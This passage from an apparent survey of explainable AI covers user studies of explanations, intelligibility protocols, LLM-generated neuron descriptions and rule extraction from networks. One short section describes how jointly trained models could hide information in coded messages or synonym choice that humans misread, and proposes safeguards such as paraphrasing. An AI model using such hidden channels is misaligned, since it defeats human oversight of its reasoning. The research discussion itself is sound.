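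Only the group that saw both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions of the AI than the group that saw none. The reward bars helped people predict the AI's decisions more than the saliency maps did, but every group predicted some decisions well and others badly. The researchers found no evidence that any group's predictions improved during the session. So people could learn to describe the AI somewhat better without reliably getting better at predicting it, and a study with only one of these measures would have missed that difference.

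Dodge and colleagues suspected that people struggled to form a coherent picture of the AI because the AI had no coherent model of the game. They built a new AI that looked ahead through possible future moves, and showed users the resulting tree. In a study with 22 students, the 11 who saw the tree made 48 remarks about the AI's reasoning that drew on the explanation, while the 11 whose explanations did not include future moves made 20. This is evidence that people used the tree, but weaker evidence that they understood it. The researchers counted some remarks as "bug reports" when the participant merely found the explanation confusing.

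Researchers also tried changing how people used the explanations. They adapted the after-action review, which the US Army devised in the 1970s to learn from its operations. In the adapted version, a user says what she thinks should happen next, watches what happens, explains why it happened, and writes down what she learned. In a later experiment, two groups of experienced players received the same explanations and looked for flaws in the AI's reasoning. The group that followed the review procedure found flaws with significantly better precision and recall.

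This may be the most useful result of the series, because both groups got the same explanations. It also complicates any claim that one type of explanation works better than another, since that may depend on what users are asked to do with the explanation. Dodge and colleagues think that predicting the AI's move first kept people from passively going along with it, much as a cognitive forcing function would. They didn't test that step separately, so another part of the procedure may have caused the difference.

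### Explanations that do harm

If interpreting an explanation takes effort, people might sometimes do better without one. Ai and colleagues tried to measure this in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), the preprint of their 2021 article, by studying people who learned simple games with the help of machine-learned rules. Their test resembles the one for Michie's ultra-strong machine learning, which requires a system to make people better at the task themselves. An explanation is beneficial if the rules improve a person's play and harmful if they make it worse.

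Ai and colleagues expected harm when the rules were complex and hard to carry out in one's head. A rule that tells a player to check every reply to every reply may be correct, but she will lose track halfway and might have done better by trusting her instincts. The researchers therefore proposed a "cognitive window", a limit on how demanding a useful explanation can be.

Baskar and colleagues warn that writing an explanation in logic may not be enough to make it intelligible, citing the harmful explanations that Ai and colleagues identified. The rules in such a case are readable and faithful, so neither a quick read nor a faithfulness test would reveal the problem. An experiment that only compares two explanations could also miss it, because one may beat the other even when both are worse than no explanation. To detect this, the experiment needs a group that receives no explanation.

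### Why the results conflict

Some studies find that explanations improve decisions and others find that they don't, partly because researchers make different comparisons. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many experiments), separates "human augmentation", where a person with AI does better than a person alone, from "human-AI synergy", where the combination does better than either the person or the AI alone. The selective loan officer from the earlier example got 70% of decisions right on his own and gets 88.5% right with the model. That 18.5-point gain is augmentation, but the model alone is right 95% of the time, 6.5 points more than the pair, so there is no synergy. Researchers could therefore call the same result a success or a failure, depending on which comparison they make.

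The share of wrong advice in an experiment matters for the same reason. If explanations mostly help when the AI is wrong, as Turek concluded, experimenters will find little benefit when the AI is nearly always right. If they include many of the AI's mistakes, they will find more benefit and may overstate how much explanations help in ordinary use.

Feedback is another difference, since people can only learn when to distrust a system if they find out that it was wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human--AI synergy* (2025) identifies ten studies that gave participants feedback on their performance during the main task. Several tested people both with and without explanations, on tasks such as predicting whether offenders would reoffend and answering law-school admission questions. Two studies together contributed 48 measured effects, while four others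 contributed one each, so a simple average would mostly reflect two research designs. Real loan officers get worse feedback than these participants did, because a lender eventually learns which of its borrowers failed to repay but never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

Most of this evidence concerns choices between fixed options or estimates of a number. In the 2024 meta-analysis, only 34 of the effects, or 9%, came from tasks where people created something open-ended. Among the ten studies with feedback, the only creative task was translating computer code, and it involved no explanations. Applying these results to someone who drafts a report with a language model and asks it to justify each paragraph is therefore risky. She has no fixed answers to accept or reject, and the model can justify a bad paragraph as fluently as a good one. To study this case, experimenters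 would have to include bad paragraphs and see whether she keeps them.

### How few papers test with people

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), Suh, Hurley and colleagues tried to count how often researchers run any of these tests. With a professional librarian, they searched the titles and abstracts in Scopus, a large database of research papers, for words such as "explainable" or "interpretable" close to "AI" or "machine learning", or for the abbreviation XAI. After excluding reviews and papers not in English, they had 18,254 papers.

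They then narrowed the search to papers that also contained a phrase such as "human experiment", "user feedback" or "end-user evaluation", which left 253. Three people scored each paper by hand, and the team excluded 16 as off topic. Of the remaining 237 papers, 128 had tested their method with people and 109 had not. The headline figure of 0.7% is 128 divided by 18,254.

That figure is a minimum, and the true share is probably a good deal higher. Suh and colleagues read only the papers that passed the second search and counted all the others as having no human test. The search phrases included "user test" and "user interview" but not "user study", the term many researchers would use, so a paper whose abstract used only that term would count as untested. Suh and colleagues point out that even if they had missed nine in ten of the papers with tests, the share would be only 7%. But they also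 cite a 2023 review by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one in five tested with users. The two reviews cover different collections of papers, so one figure can't be used to correct the other, but by either figure a large majority of papers lack such a test.

Not every XAI paper needs a user study. Suh and colleagues accept that when a scientist uses XAI to discover a principle, other experts can check the principle itself. They are more critical of papers that call an explanation obviously clear because it is short or written in plain language. Some developers worked with experts in the field but did no further testing. That isn't a safe substitute either, since Siu, Leahy and Mann found in 2023 that experts can be vastly overconfident about their understanding of methods they helped to design.

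The 109 papers without a test are perhaps more informative than the 0.7%, because all of them used words that suggest one. Some only compared the system's output with labels people had supplied earlier. The 128 tests varied in quality. Thirteen papers didn't report how many people took part, and several relied on two or three experts. Many recruited students to judge tools meant for pilots or doctors. In many cases the researchers simply asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or had them choose between it and an alternative with grammatical errors or flawed logic.

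## Representing reasons to other AI systems

Testing an explanation on people is slow and expensive, and some explanations are meant for other programs instead of people. In *Machine Reasoning Explainability*, Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020) imagine four programs that keep part of a mobile network running. The first forecasts that delays will exceed 25 milliseconds within the next 20 minutes. The second looks for the cause, such as a congested port on a router. The third looks for another route for the traffic, and the fourth plans the change.

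Each program would help the next one more by passing on its reasons along with its result. If the first program reports which measurements drove its forecast, the second can use them to decide where to look. If the third finds that no route exists, the work can continue if it also reports which requirements conflict, because another program can then relax one of them, perhaps by allowing the traffic to pass through more links.

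An AI system can use another system's reasons to cooperate with it or to check it. A program that audits a lender can't tell a refusal based on debt from one based on postcode if it sees only the refusals. Some AI monitors check another system by reading its written reasoning. A model in training can also learn from another model's reasons as well as from its answers.

Researchers have paid little attention to representing reasons to other AI systems under the name of XAI. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (Saeed and Omlin, 2021) collects the research directions proposed in 58 papers. Three of those papers proposed work on machine-to-machine explanation, while 23 proposed more formal definitions and measures.

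### What changes when the reader is a machine

People can only follow a rule that is short and takes little calculation, a limit Michie called the human window. A program can work through a million numbers without losing its place, and it doesn't need them labelled in English. But programs have limits too, and Baskar and colleagues point out that, by symmetry, there should be a "machine window", which Michie did not consider.

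In work on drug design, Dash and colleagues gave neural networks some of what chemists know about molecules, written as logical statements. With these statements, one kind of network predicted better on 71 of 73 datasets and worse on two. Graph neural networks did better on 63, the same on nine and worse on one. They already take in which atoms are bonded to each other, so the statements may have added less.

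A program has no useful opinion on whether an explanation was satisfying, so researchers measure how much better it performs:

gain = share right with the explanation − share right without it

Suppose a broker's program has to predict the small lender's decisions on all eight possible applicants. Without help, it guesses "refused" every time and gets 5 of 8 right. The lender's program then sends the rule (a steady income, and either a clean record or a guarantor), and the broker's program gets all eight right, a gain of 3/8.

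The lender's program could achieve the same gain by sending 00000111, a list of the eight decisions in an agreed order. With more questions on the form, such a list soon becomes far longer than a rule. A fair comparison of explanations therefore has to fix the bandwidth, the amount of information allowed in each message. Otherwise the longest message tends to score best, and no message scores better than a complete copy of the model.

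The comparison also has to hold the receiver's prior information constant. A program that starts with the assumption that the lender approves everyone with a steady income gets 7 of 8 cases right unaided, so the same rule gives it a gain of only 1/8. A program that already stores the lender's rulebook might need only the message "rule 7". If two explanations go to programs with different prior information, the difference in gain is poor evidence of which explanation is better.

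### The protocol of Baskar and colleagues

The protocol that Baskar and colleagues proposed for a person and a machine works for any two agents that can predict and explain. Each agent needs five functions:

- PREDICT gives its prediction for a case.
- EXPLAIN gives its explanation of that prediction.
- LEARN updates its model in the light of what it has received.
- MATCH tests whether two predictions match.
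- AGREE tests whether two explanations agree.

One agent opens the session by sending a prediction and an explanation. The other compares them with its own and chooses a reply:

| | Explanations agree | Explanations disagree |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictions match** | ratify | revise or refute |
| **Predictions differ** | revise or refute | reject |

Where the table gives two options, the receiver first tries to learn from the message. It replies "revise" if its new prediction and explanation both fit the sender's, and "refute" otherwise. The reply includes the receiver's current prediction and explanation, so the exchange can continue.

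The three conditions under which an explanation counts as intelligible apply in both directions, which gives six axioms:

| | A person explains to a machine | A machine explains to a person |
|---|---|---|
| **Confirmation** | The machine ratifies the explanation. | The person ratifies the explanation. |
| **Refutability** | The machine refutes it. | The person refutes it. |
| **Performance** | It improves the machine's performance. | It improves the person's performance. |

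Any one of these is enough, and an explanation that meets none of them may still be intelligible.

The protocol uses a stricter test based only on the labels of the replies. A session is one-way intelligible for an agent if that agent ratifies or revises at least once and never rejects. It is two-way intelligible if this is true of both agents.

Here is a short session between the lender's program and the broker's, about our applicant with a steady income, a past default and no guarantor:

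1. The lender's program opens: refused, because of the default and the missing guarantor.
2. The broker's program had also predicted a refusal, but because of the default alone. The predictions match and the explanations don't. It changes its model so that a guarantor can make up for a default, and replies "revise", now citing both facts.
3. The lender's program finds that both parts fit and replies "ratify".
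4. The broker's program ends the session.

Each program has ratified or revised once and neither has rejected, so the session is two-way intelligible. If the broker's program had predicted an approval because of her steady income, its prediction and its reason would both have differed from the other program's, and it would have replied "reject".

Under the stricter test, an agent that only ever refutes has not found the other intelligible, although this contradicts one of the axioms. For the chest X-rays mentioned earlier, the radiologist judged the system's explanations of 30 images, and Baskar and colleagues translate her verdicts into 17 ratifications, 11 refutations and two rejections. Only the 17 ratifications pass the stricter test. Baskar and colleagues defend excluding refutations by pointing out that someone who refutes a mathematical proof may have found a mistake or may not have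 followed the proof, and the label "refute" is the same in both cases.

Passing the test doesn't make an explanation true. If the lender's program had wrongly given the applicant's salary as its reason and the broker's program had revised its model to fit, the session would still have passed. Baskar and colleagues prove a limited safeguard using an "oracle", a source of predictions that are always correct. If either agent has the oracle's prediction for a case and the two agents agree, both will predict correctly under certain conditions. But the oracle gives no reasons, so the agents can still agree on a false reason.

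The agents also need a shared idea of when two explanations agree, so for explanations in ordinary language somebody has to supply a judge.

### Trying the protocol with a language model

In *Multi-Turn Human–LLM Interaction Through the Lens of a Two-Way Intelligibility Protocol*, Mestha, Sathyanarayana and colleagues (2024) used a language model as the judge. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, diagnosed chest X-rays and proposed ways to synthesise drug molecules. Chemists took part in the drug sessions, while a database of diagnoses and reports by radiologists replaced the human partner for the X-rays. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026), a survey of the protocols that AI agents use to communicate, describes the arrangement as a shared message board with a scheduler that calls on the two sides in turn.

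Of 20 X-ray sessions, 19 were two-way intelligible (the median of five runs). In the drug sessions with two chemists of different expertise, the figures were 19 and 17 out of 20. The rules made these high figures easier to achieve, because a session could run to ten messages and neither side could reject until they had exchanged a minimum number.

The X-ray result is also odd because it implies that the model's explanations were intelligible to a database, which understands nothing. The database could not revise its answers, so a session passed only if the model's diagnosis matched the stored one and the judge found the two reports consistent. That is a useful check on the model's answers, but calling it understanding seems overstated.

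The sessions contain some evidence that the model could make use of criticism. In one set, the chemist and the model agreed within three messages in eight of the 20 drug sessions, and after a series of refutations and revisions in seven more. In the X-ray sessions, the model's accuracy on test cases rose as the sessions got longer. The model changed its answer in those sessions only if the change improved its results on a separate set of cases. The sessions with the two chemists had no such requirement, and Mestha and colleagues found that the model could count as understanding the chemist without performing any better.

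The same software could connect two AI systems, but in these experiments one side was always a person or a record that people wrote. Because a session can pass without any gain, experiments on machine readers need to measure the gain directly.

### A student model that learns from a teacher

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) trained student models to imitate a teacher model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. The students learned from the teacher's verdicts, with or without explanations. Each explanation marked the 10% of words in a review that a given method ranked as most important to the verdict, so every method marked the same number of words in each review.

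Training either pushed a student's attention towards the marked words or taught the student to predict the marks as well as the verdict.

No student saw any marks during the test, because marks can give the answer away. For example, a teacher could mark the first tenth of every review it considers positive and the second tenth of every review it considers negative. A student that saw these marks in the test could score 100% without learning anything about the reviews. Pruthi and colleagues included this trick as a control, along with marking randomly chosen words.

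The table shows how often two students agreed with the teacher on new reviews. BERT is a language model already trained on a large body of text, and the teacher was the same type of model. The Bi-LSTM is an older design.

| Words marked | BERT student, 1,000 reviews | Bi-LSTM student, 4,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| none | 91.5% | 71.1% |
| random words | 90.6% | 75.8% |
| first or second tenth (the trick) | 82.8% | 77.4% |
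| LIME | 91.3% | 77.1% |
| Integrated Gradients | 92.6% | 78.8% |
| the teacher's attention | 93.9% | 78.1% |

The BERT student gained 2.4 points from the teacher's attention and nothing from LIME, and the trick made it much worse. The Bi-LSTM appears to have gained seven points from the teacher's attention, but it also gained 4.7 points from random words, which contain no information about the teacher's reasons. The 4.7-point gain was not statistically significant, so it may be chance. Still, up to two-thirds of the seven points might have come from the extra training task, regardless of which words were marked.

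The amount of explanation also mattered. Giving a student the teacher's attention to every word, instead of only the top tenth, raised its score by another 0.9 points with 500 reviews but by only 0.1 with 2,000. Examples and explanations partly replace each other, so explanations help most when the student has seen few examples. In a similar experiment on answering questions, explanations added 7.9 points with 250 examples and nothing with 16,000.

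A student could also get a perfect score by copying the teacher's weights. Pruthi and colleagues prevented this by allowing only formats that people can read and by using several kinds of student, since a student with a different design from the teacher can't copy its weights. The rankings of the methods were moderately similar across the different students.

These rankings differ from those from removal tests. LIME came first on two such measures but was among the least helpful methods for the students. Pruthi and colleagues suspect that LIME has an advantage in removal tests because it builds its explanations from sentences with words missing, much like the sentences used in those tests.

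They then replaced the student models with 30 crowdworkers. Each saw 60 reviews, 40 of them with explanations, and had to guess the teacher's classification of 20 new ones. The teacher was wrong about half of the reviews, so that the workers couldn't succeed just by judging the reviews themselves. They were right 75% of the time after seeing random words, 69% after seeing the teacher's attention and 68% after LIME. None of the differences was statistically significant. The groups were too small to rule out a benefit, but the results give no evidence that the explanations that helped the student models also helped people.

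### One model describes a neuron, another predicts it

Both people and AI systems can read an explanation in words. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to explain the neurons of a much older model, GPT-2 XL. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that GPT-4 received the five 64-token excerpts on which a neuron was most active, and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. A second copy of GPT-4 received only this description and some new text, and predicted the neuron's activity at each token on a scale from 0 to 10. The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and the real activity.

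Suppose, with invented figures, that the new text is "my mother and aunt", the neuron's real activity on the four words is 0, 8, 0, 4, and the description is "the word *mother*". The second copy predicts 0, 10, 0, 0. The correlation between predicted and real activity is 0.87, a very good score, although the description misses that the neuron also responds to *aunt*.

Few real descriptions did as well. Of 307,200 neurons, just over 1,000 had a description that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly, that people wrote better ones than GPT-4, and that most of the well-explained neurons were "not very interesting". The descriptions also covered only the text that activates a neuron, not how that activation comes about or how the neuron affects the model's output.

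*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) checked whether a neuron responds to all the text that fits its description and to no other text, and whether changing the neuron affects the output as the description implies. Even the descriptions in which GPT-4 had most confidence often failed the first check, and they had little or no success on the second.

According to *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), researchers extended the basic method from neurons to sparse autoencoder features, which tend to be easier to describe. Automatically describing a whole circuit was still unsolved. *Circuit Insights* (2025) reports that descriptions improve when they draw on both what activates a feature and what it promotes in the output.

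Many researchers also replaced the token-by-token prediction with simpler yes-or-no questions. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) uses two kinds. In detection, a model reads the description and a sentence, and judges whether anything in the sentence activates the feature. In fuzzing, it judges only whether the highlighted words do. Describing and scoring 540 features this way cost about $50, including $45 for scoring.

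Fuzzing scores can be high even when the scorer ignores the description. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined stored tests of 500 features of the small version of GPT-2. The software had centred most of the examples with an active feature on the word with the strongest activity, so the middle word was nearly always highlighted in those examples and almost never in the ones without activity. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle word was highlighted, without reading the description, scored 0.979 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. The language models that read the descriptions scored 0.838.

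The stored tests didn't record which words were highlighted, so Chen had to reconstruct the highlights. Under a different assumption about them, the rule's score falls to 0.880 and its lead could be chance. However, a second rule that only counts the highlighted words scored 0.969 without depending on that assumption. The language models probably weren't using the trick, since they rarely followed it in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer. Their scores still can't show how much they learned from the descriptions.

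The remedy resembles the use of random words in the experiment by Pruthi and colleagues. Chen cut ordinary text at random points and had a commercial model, Jev, use descriptions of 49 features to predict their activity. The average correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 when the descriptions were shuffled among the features. The descriptions therefore contained information that another model could use, but they were far from a full account of what the features do.

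Researchers still use both kinds of test. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents token-by-token prediction from a description of 10 to 20 tokens as typical. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two models from different developers, Qwen and Mistral, each describe features in one sentence of at most 120 tokens and test each other's descriptions. Some of the test passages activate a similar feature but not the one described, so a vague description should do badly on them.

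### Explanations that only machines can follow

The definition of gain doesn't require that a person be able to read the message. If developers trained two models together and rewarded them only for the receiver's gain, the models might well end up using messages like 00000111. They might also produce ordinary English in which the choice of synonyms carries the information, so that a person reading it would wrongly think they understood the message.

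Allowing only readable formats doesn't solve this. In the review example, the highlighted words were readable, but the verdict was hidden in whether they fell in the first or second tenth of the review. Testing the message on a model that was not trained with the sender is a better safeguard, because a private code works only if the receiver has learned it. Qwen and Mistral were at least trained separately. Researchers could also have a third model paraphrase each message before delivery. If the gain disappears although the meaning is unchanged, it must have depended on the exact wording.

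But some explanations may be hard to follow even if they aren't in code. OpenAI pointed out that a neuron could represent a concept that people don't understand or have no word for. Any short English description of that concept would then be approximate, even if the system that wrote it was honest.

An AI reader could translate such messages for people, much as GPT-4 turned a neuron's activity into a sentence. Researchers can measure what the translation loses by giving it to a fresh model and checking that model's predictions. Suppose a translator turns 00000111 into "the lender approves anyone with a steady income". A program given the digits would predict all eight decisions correctly, while one given the sentence would be wrong about our applicant, who would also read the sentence and expect a loan.

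A better translation would mention the default and the guarantor. Even if a second model then predicted every decision correctly, the lender would need to test the translation on applicants, because explanations that had helped the student models showed no sign of helping the crowdworkers.

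## How the two tasks compare with knowledge discovery

A lender that wants to know which borrowers repay could study its old loan records directly instead of its model. The field of knowledge discovery develops ways to do this. Like XAI researchers, people in this field look for something hidden and try to put it in a form that others can use, but they look in data rather than in the behaviour of a model.

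The name dates from 1989, when researchers held the first workshop on "knowledge discovery in databases". In what became the classic definition, Fayyad, Piatetsky-Shapiro and Smyth (1996), in *Knowledge Discovery and Data Mining*, describe a non-trivial process of identifying "valid, novel, potentially useful, and ultimately understandable patterns in data". A pattern may be a rule about some of the records or a model fitted to them. The process is non-trivial if it involves some search or inference, so calculating the average salary of all borrowers wouldn't count. They explain the four criteria as follows:

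- A valid pattern holds on new data with some degree of certainty.
- A novel pattern is new at least to the system, and preferably to the user.
- A potentially useful pattern leads to some benefit, such as money saved.
- An understandable pattern makes sense to people, if not immediately then after further processing.

Their companion article, *From Data Mining to Knowledge Discovery in Databases* (1996), uses loans as its example. It plots 23 past borrowers by income and debt and marks the ones who defaulted. One simple pattern is that people with incomes above some threshold tend to repay. An analyst could check whether this pattern is valid by testing it on other borrowers. It is easy to understand and might save the lender money, but it is hardly novel, since any loan officer could have suggested it. The article also notes that a neural network might separate the two groups more accurately,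 but nobody could state its boundary as a short rule.

Fayyad and colleagues suggest combining such criteria into a score for how interesting a pattern is. They count a pattern as knowledge if it scores above a threshold the user chooses. This is a practical convention, and they say they aren't trying to define knowledge as a philosopher would.

The demand for understandable results is older than the field's name. In 1983 Ryszard Michalski, one of the founders of machine learning, proposed that a computer learning from examples should produce symbolic descriptions similar in meaning and structure to those a human expert might produce from the same examples. This requirement concerns the form of the result, so it doesn't conflict with novelty, because a program could write a rule as an expert would about something no expert had noticed.

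Michalski's demand is riskier in XAI because a model may work in a way no expert would describe. An expert would explain 36 + 59 by carrying the 1, but there was no sign in Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal features that it had added the numbers that way.

### Nine steps from records to knowledge

Fayyad and colleagues divide the process into nine steps. Here is how a lender might follow them:

1. Learn about the subject and decide on a goal from the customer's point of view. The lender wants to know what distinguishes borrowers who default.
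2. Select the data, perhaps all personal loans from the last five years.
3. Clean the data. Someone has to decide, for example, what to do with blank answers.
4. Reduce the data to useful features, such as an average balance in place of sixty monthly ones.
5. Choose a type of method that suits the goal. Here it is classification, which sorts cases into groups.
6. Choose a particular algorithm. A lender that cares more about understanding its borrowers than about predicting them might prefer a decision tree to a neural network.
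7. Run the algorithm to search for patterns. This step is data mining.
8. Interpret the patterns, perhaps with the help of charts, and return to an earlier step if necessary.
9. Use the knowledge or write it down, and check whether it conflicts with what the lender believed before.

People often call the whole process data mining, but Fayyad and colleagues reserve the term for step 7. They observed in 1996 that most earlier work had concentrated on that step, although the others were just as important. Running algorithms blindly can turn up meaningless patterns. For example, if a program tests 10,000 patterns in random data and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of accepting each, it will accept about ten. XAI researchers run the same risk when they search millions of internal features for one that seems to match a concept.

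An engineer could apply the same steps to a model, using the inputs she gives it and the outputs it returns as her database. Choosing the audience would be part of step 1, discovering the reasons would be step 7, and representing them would be much of step 8. She could also invent an applicant and see at once what the model does, which is an advantage over a lender studying borrowers, who can't invent one to see whether he repays.

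### The four criteria and the two tasks

| Criterion | Knowledge discovery | XAI |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The pattern holds for new data. | An explanation must be faithful to the model, including where the model is wrong about the data. |
| Novel | The pattern is new to the system and preferably to the user. | An explanation may confirm what everyone suspected. |
| Useful | Somebody benefits from the pattern. | The audience can act on the explanation, for example by contesting a decision or repairing the model. |
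| Understandable | People can make sense of the pattern, at least after further processing. | A particular audience can make sense of the explanation. |

Validity and faithfulness play similar roles, since each prevents people from accepting a false result because it is readable. But a result can have one without the other. Suppose a model correctly predicted whether 80 of 100 borrowers would repay, and a readable rule gives the same prediction as the model for 95 of them. The rule differs from the model in five cases. At worst the model was right in all five, and at best it was wrong in all five, so the rule is right about somewhere between 75 and 85 borrowers. In general,

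accuracy of the rule ≥ accuracy of the model − share of cases where they disagree

A rule that matched a bad model perfectly would be just as bad a guide to borrowers, though an engineer could still use it. And a rule that the lender mined from its records might be right about 90 borrowers without describing the model at all. (Matching outputs is only a minimum requirement for faithfulness, as the bank's salary rule showed.)

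Novelty matters much less in XAI than in knowledge discovery. An engineer who suspects that a model relies on postcodes and confirms it has a good explanation. Fayyad and colleagues distinguish verification, where a system tests the user's own hypothesis, from discovery, where it finds new patterns by itself. They were mainly interested in discovery, whereas XAI needs both. Something like novelty does matter in representation, because the refused applicant gains little from a letter that mentions only the default she already knew about, even if the letter is true.

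Both fields have trouble measuring whether people understand a result. Fayyad and colleagues acknowledged that novelty and understandability are much more subjective than accuracy, and suggested using simplicity as a stand-in, measured for example by the number of bits needed to describe a pattern. *Explainable and interpretable machine learning and data mining* (Atzmueller, Fürnkranz and colleagues, 2024) points out that a shorter description isn't always easier to understand, since even textbooks may contain a lot of repetition. It also observes that the more effort a measure takes, the less often researchers use it. Many papers only state that a model belongs to a readable type or count its parts. Fewer consider what its conditions mean, and user studies are rarer still.

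Standards from knowledge discovery don't always carry over to explainable AI. In 2001 Pazzani and colleagues found that experts were more willing to accept rules that respected monotonicity constraints, such as the constraint that a higher income should never count against a loan applicant. This preference is sensible when someone mines loan records, because a rule that breaks the constraint may well reflect noise. But if a model really does penalise some applicants for earning more, an explanation of the model has to include that, even if it looks odd to an expert, because it may be the fault the engineer is looking for.

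### TREPAN

Fayyad and colleagues thought that description tended to matter more than prediction in knowledge discovery, whereas prediction came first in many applications of machine learning. In the 1990s researchers began trying to extract readable descriptions from networks already trained to predict. The two fields overlap most in this work, because the network is both a model to explain and a source of knowledge about the data.

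TREPAN, a well-known early method that Craven and Shavlik published in 1996, extracts a decision tree from a trained network. It grows the tree one question at a time, as an ordinary tree-learning program would, but it learns to predict the network's answers rather than the true outcomes.

TREPAN also uses the engineer's freedom to invent cases. If a lender has 1,000 records, each branch holds about 62 of them on average after four yes-or-no questions, and about two after nine. An ordinary program would soon have too little evidence to choose the next question, but TREPAN can generate more cases that fit the branch and run them through the network.

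A tree extracted in this way may not be the only one that fits. According to Atzmueller and colleagues, Zhou and others showed in 2023 that decision trees extracted from black boxes can vary substantially, and proposed a way to make them more stable. If two runs produce different trees that match the network about equally well, an engineer can't tell from that match alone which tree better describes how the network decides.

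### Recovering a grammar from a network

In *Knowledge extraction from the learning of sequences* (2019), Chraibi Kaadoud, Rougier and Alexandre distinguish "pedagogical" methods, which extract rules from a network's inputs and outputs, from "decompositional" ones, which extract them from its hidden layers. Their own method, published in a journal in 2022, is decompositional, while TREPAN is pedagogical by this definition.

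Some researchers were interested in expertise that people can't put into words. Someone can learn to type a repeating series of symbols faster without noticing the repetition. Many experts also learn by practice and can't explain all they know. A network trained on examples of their work might learn the same hidden rules, which researchers could then try to extract.

To test whether this works, Chraibi Kaadoud and colleagues started with rules they already knew. They used a grammar that the psychologist Arthur Reber devised in 1967 for experiments on human learning. It is a finite-state automaton, a set of states joined by arrows, each labelled with a letter. Following the arrows from beginning to end produces a valid sequence, such as BTXSE or BPVVE. No path produces BPSE, so it is invalid. In a harder version, the second letter must also be the second-to-last. In BTBPVVETE, for example,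 a reader has to remember the first T through the next five letters to know that another T must follow.

Their network was an LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries information forward as it goes. They proceeded as follows:

1. They trained the network on 200,000 valid sequences. Its only task was to predict the next letter, and nobody gave it the grammar.
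2. They showed it new valid sequences and recorded the activity of its hidden layer after each letter. The layer was tiny, so each record consisted of eight numbers.
3. They used k-means, a standard program that sorts similar records into a chosen number of clusters. Each cluster became a possible state of the automaton.
4. They drew an arrow from one cluster to the next whenever the network moved between them, and labelled it with the letter the network had just read.
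5. They simplified the automaton by merging states that no further sequence of letters could tell apart.
6. They checked whether the automaton accepted valid sequences from the original grammar.

Step 4 is easiest to see with a short example. Suppose the network reads the letters a, b, c, d and e, and the activity after each letter falls into clusters 0, 3, 2, 2 and 0. The program draws

start –a→ 0 –b→ 3 –c→ 2 –d→ 2 –e→ 0

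The letter d leaves the network in the same cluster, so its arrow loops from state 2 back to itself. The letter e returns the network to state 0, which already exists, so the program adds an arrow but no new state. After many sequences, the arrows form a diagram that the researchers can compare with the grammar. They also kept a version whose labels included each letter's position in the sequence, so readers could see when the network made each move.

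The table shows the share of valid sequences that the automata accepted, averaged over ten repetitions, each with 5,000 records of hidden activity. The ranges reflect different numbers of clusters.

| | More than 50 clusters | More than 100 clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Reber's grammar | 70–100% | 85–100% |
| The harder version | 85–100% | 87–100% |

These figures show that the hidden layer contained a good deal of the grammar's structure, and that the method could extract it. They don't show that the automata had captured the grammar's restrictions, because the published test of the automata used only valid sequences. An automaton with a single state, and an arrow for every letter looping back to it, would accept all valid sequences and score 100%. It would also accept BPSE and every other invalid sequence. (The 2022 slides by Chraibi Kaadoud are inconsistent on this point. One slide says that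 the validation of the automata used both kinds of sequence, and another lists the lack of such a test as a difference from earlier work.)

The automata that scored well were probably not the easiest to read. The published diagrams for the two grammars used nine or ten clusters and a small sample of the network's activity, whereas the scores in the table come from more than 50 clusters. Merging states may have made those automata smaller, but Chraibi Kaadoud and colleagues accept a trade-off. They treat the number of clusters as an adjustable setting, with more clusters giving a more precise automaton and fewer giving a more general one.

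The test also compared the automaton with the grammar, not the network, so it measured validity in the sense used in knowledge discovery. A test of faithfulness would check whether the automaton makes the same predictions as the network, including the wrong ones. The two tests give nearly the same result if the network has learned the grammar almost perfectly. If the network had learned a false rule, however, an automaton that reproduced this rule would explain the network better but score worse against the grammar.

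With real data, researchers usually don't have the grammar to check against. Chraibi Kaadoud and colleagues came closer to this situation by using electrical diagrams, where components follow one another in certain orders. They studied three diagrams totalling 147 pages by hand and wrote a grammar that experts at a company in the field approved. They then trained the network on 200,000 sequences generated from this grammar and showed the experts the extracted automaton. They preferred human judges because they wanted to find where the extracted rules differed from what experts believed, which is the last of the nine steps described by Fayyad and colleagues. They call the results preliminary. Because people had written the grammar that generated the sequences, the experiment could show that the method works on realistic rules but couldn't reveal a rule that the experts had missed.

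### Two inputs that always agree

Sometimes the same explanation can't describe both the model and the data. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an example small enough to calculate by hand.

A model has two inputs, A and B, each either 0 or 1. It outputs A and ignores B. In the data, B always equals A, and both values are equally likely. In a loan model, for example, A could be 1 if the applicant lives in a certain district and B could be 1 if she earns above a certain amount, in a town where everyone in that district, and nobody else, earns above that amount.

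For an applicant with A = B = 1, the model's output is 1. Its average output is 0.5, so the Shapley values of the two inputs add up to the remaining 0.5. With two inputs, each one's Shapley value is the average of what it adds when the other is unknown and what it adds when the other is known.

The result depends on how one fills in the unknown input. One option is to keep the known input fixed and draw the unknown one from the whole population, which breaks the correlation between them. The other is to draw the unknown input only from people who share the known one, which preserves the correlation.

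| Known inputs | Average output, correlation broken | Average output, correlation respected |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B = 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The options differ only when B alone is known. If the correlation is broken, knowing B reveals nothing about A, so the average stays at 0.5. If it is respected, B = 1 implies A = 1, and the output must be 1. With the correlation broken, the shares are

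A: 1/2 × (1 − 0.5) + 1/2 × (1 − 0.5) = **0.5**

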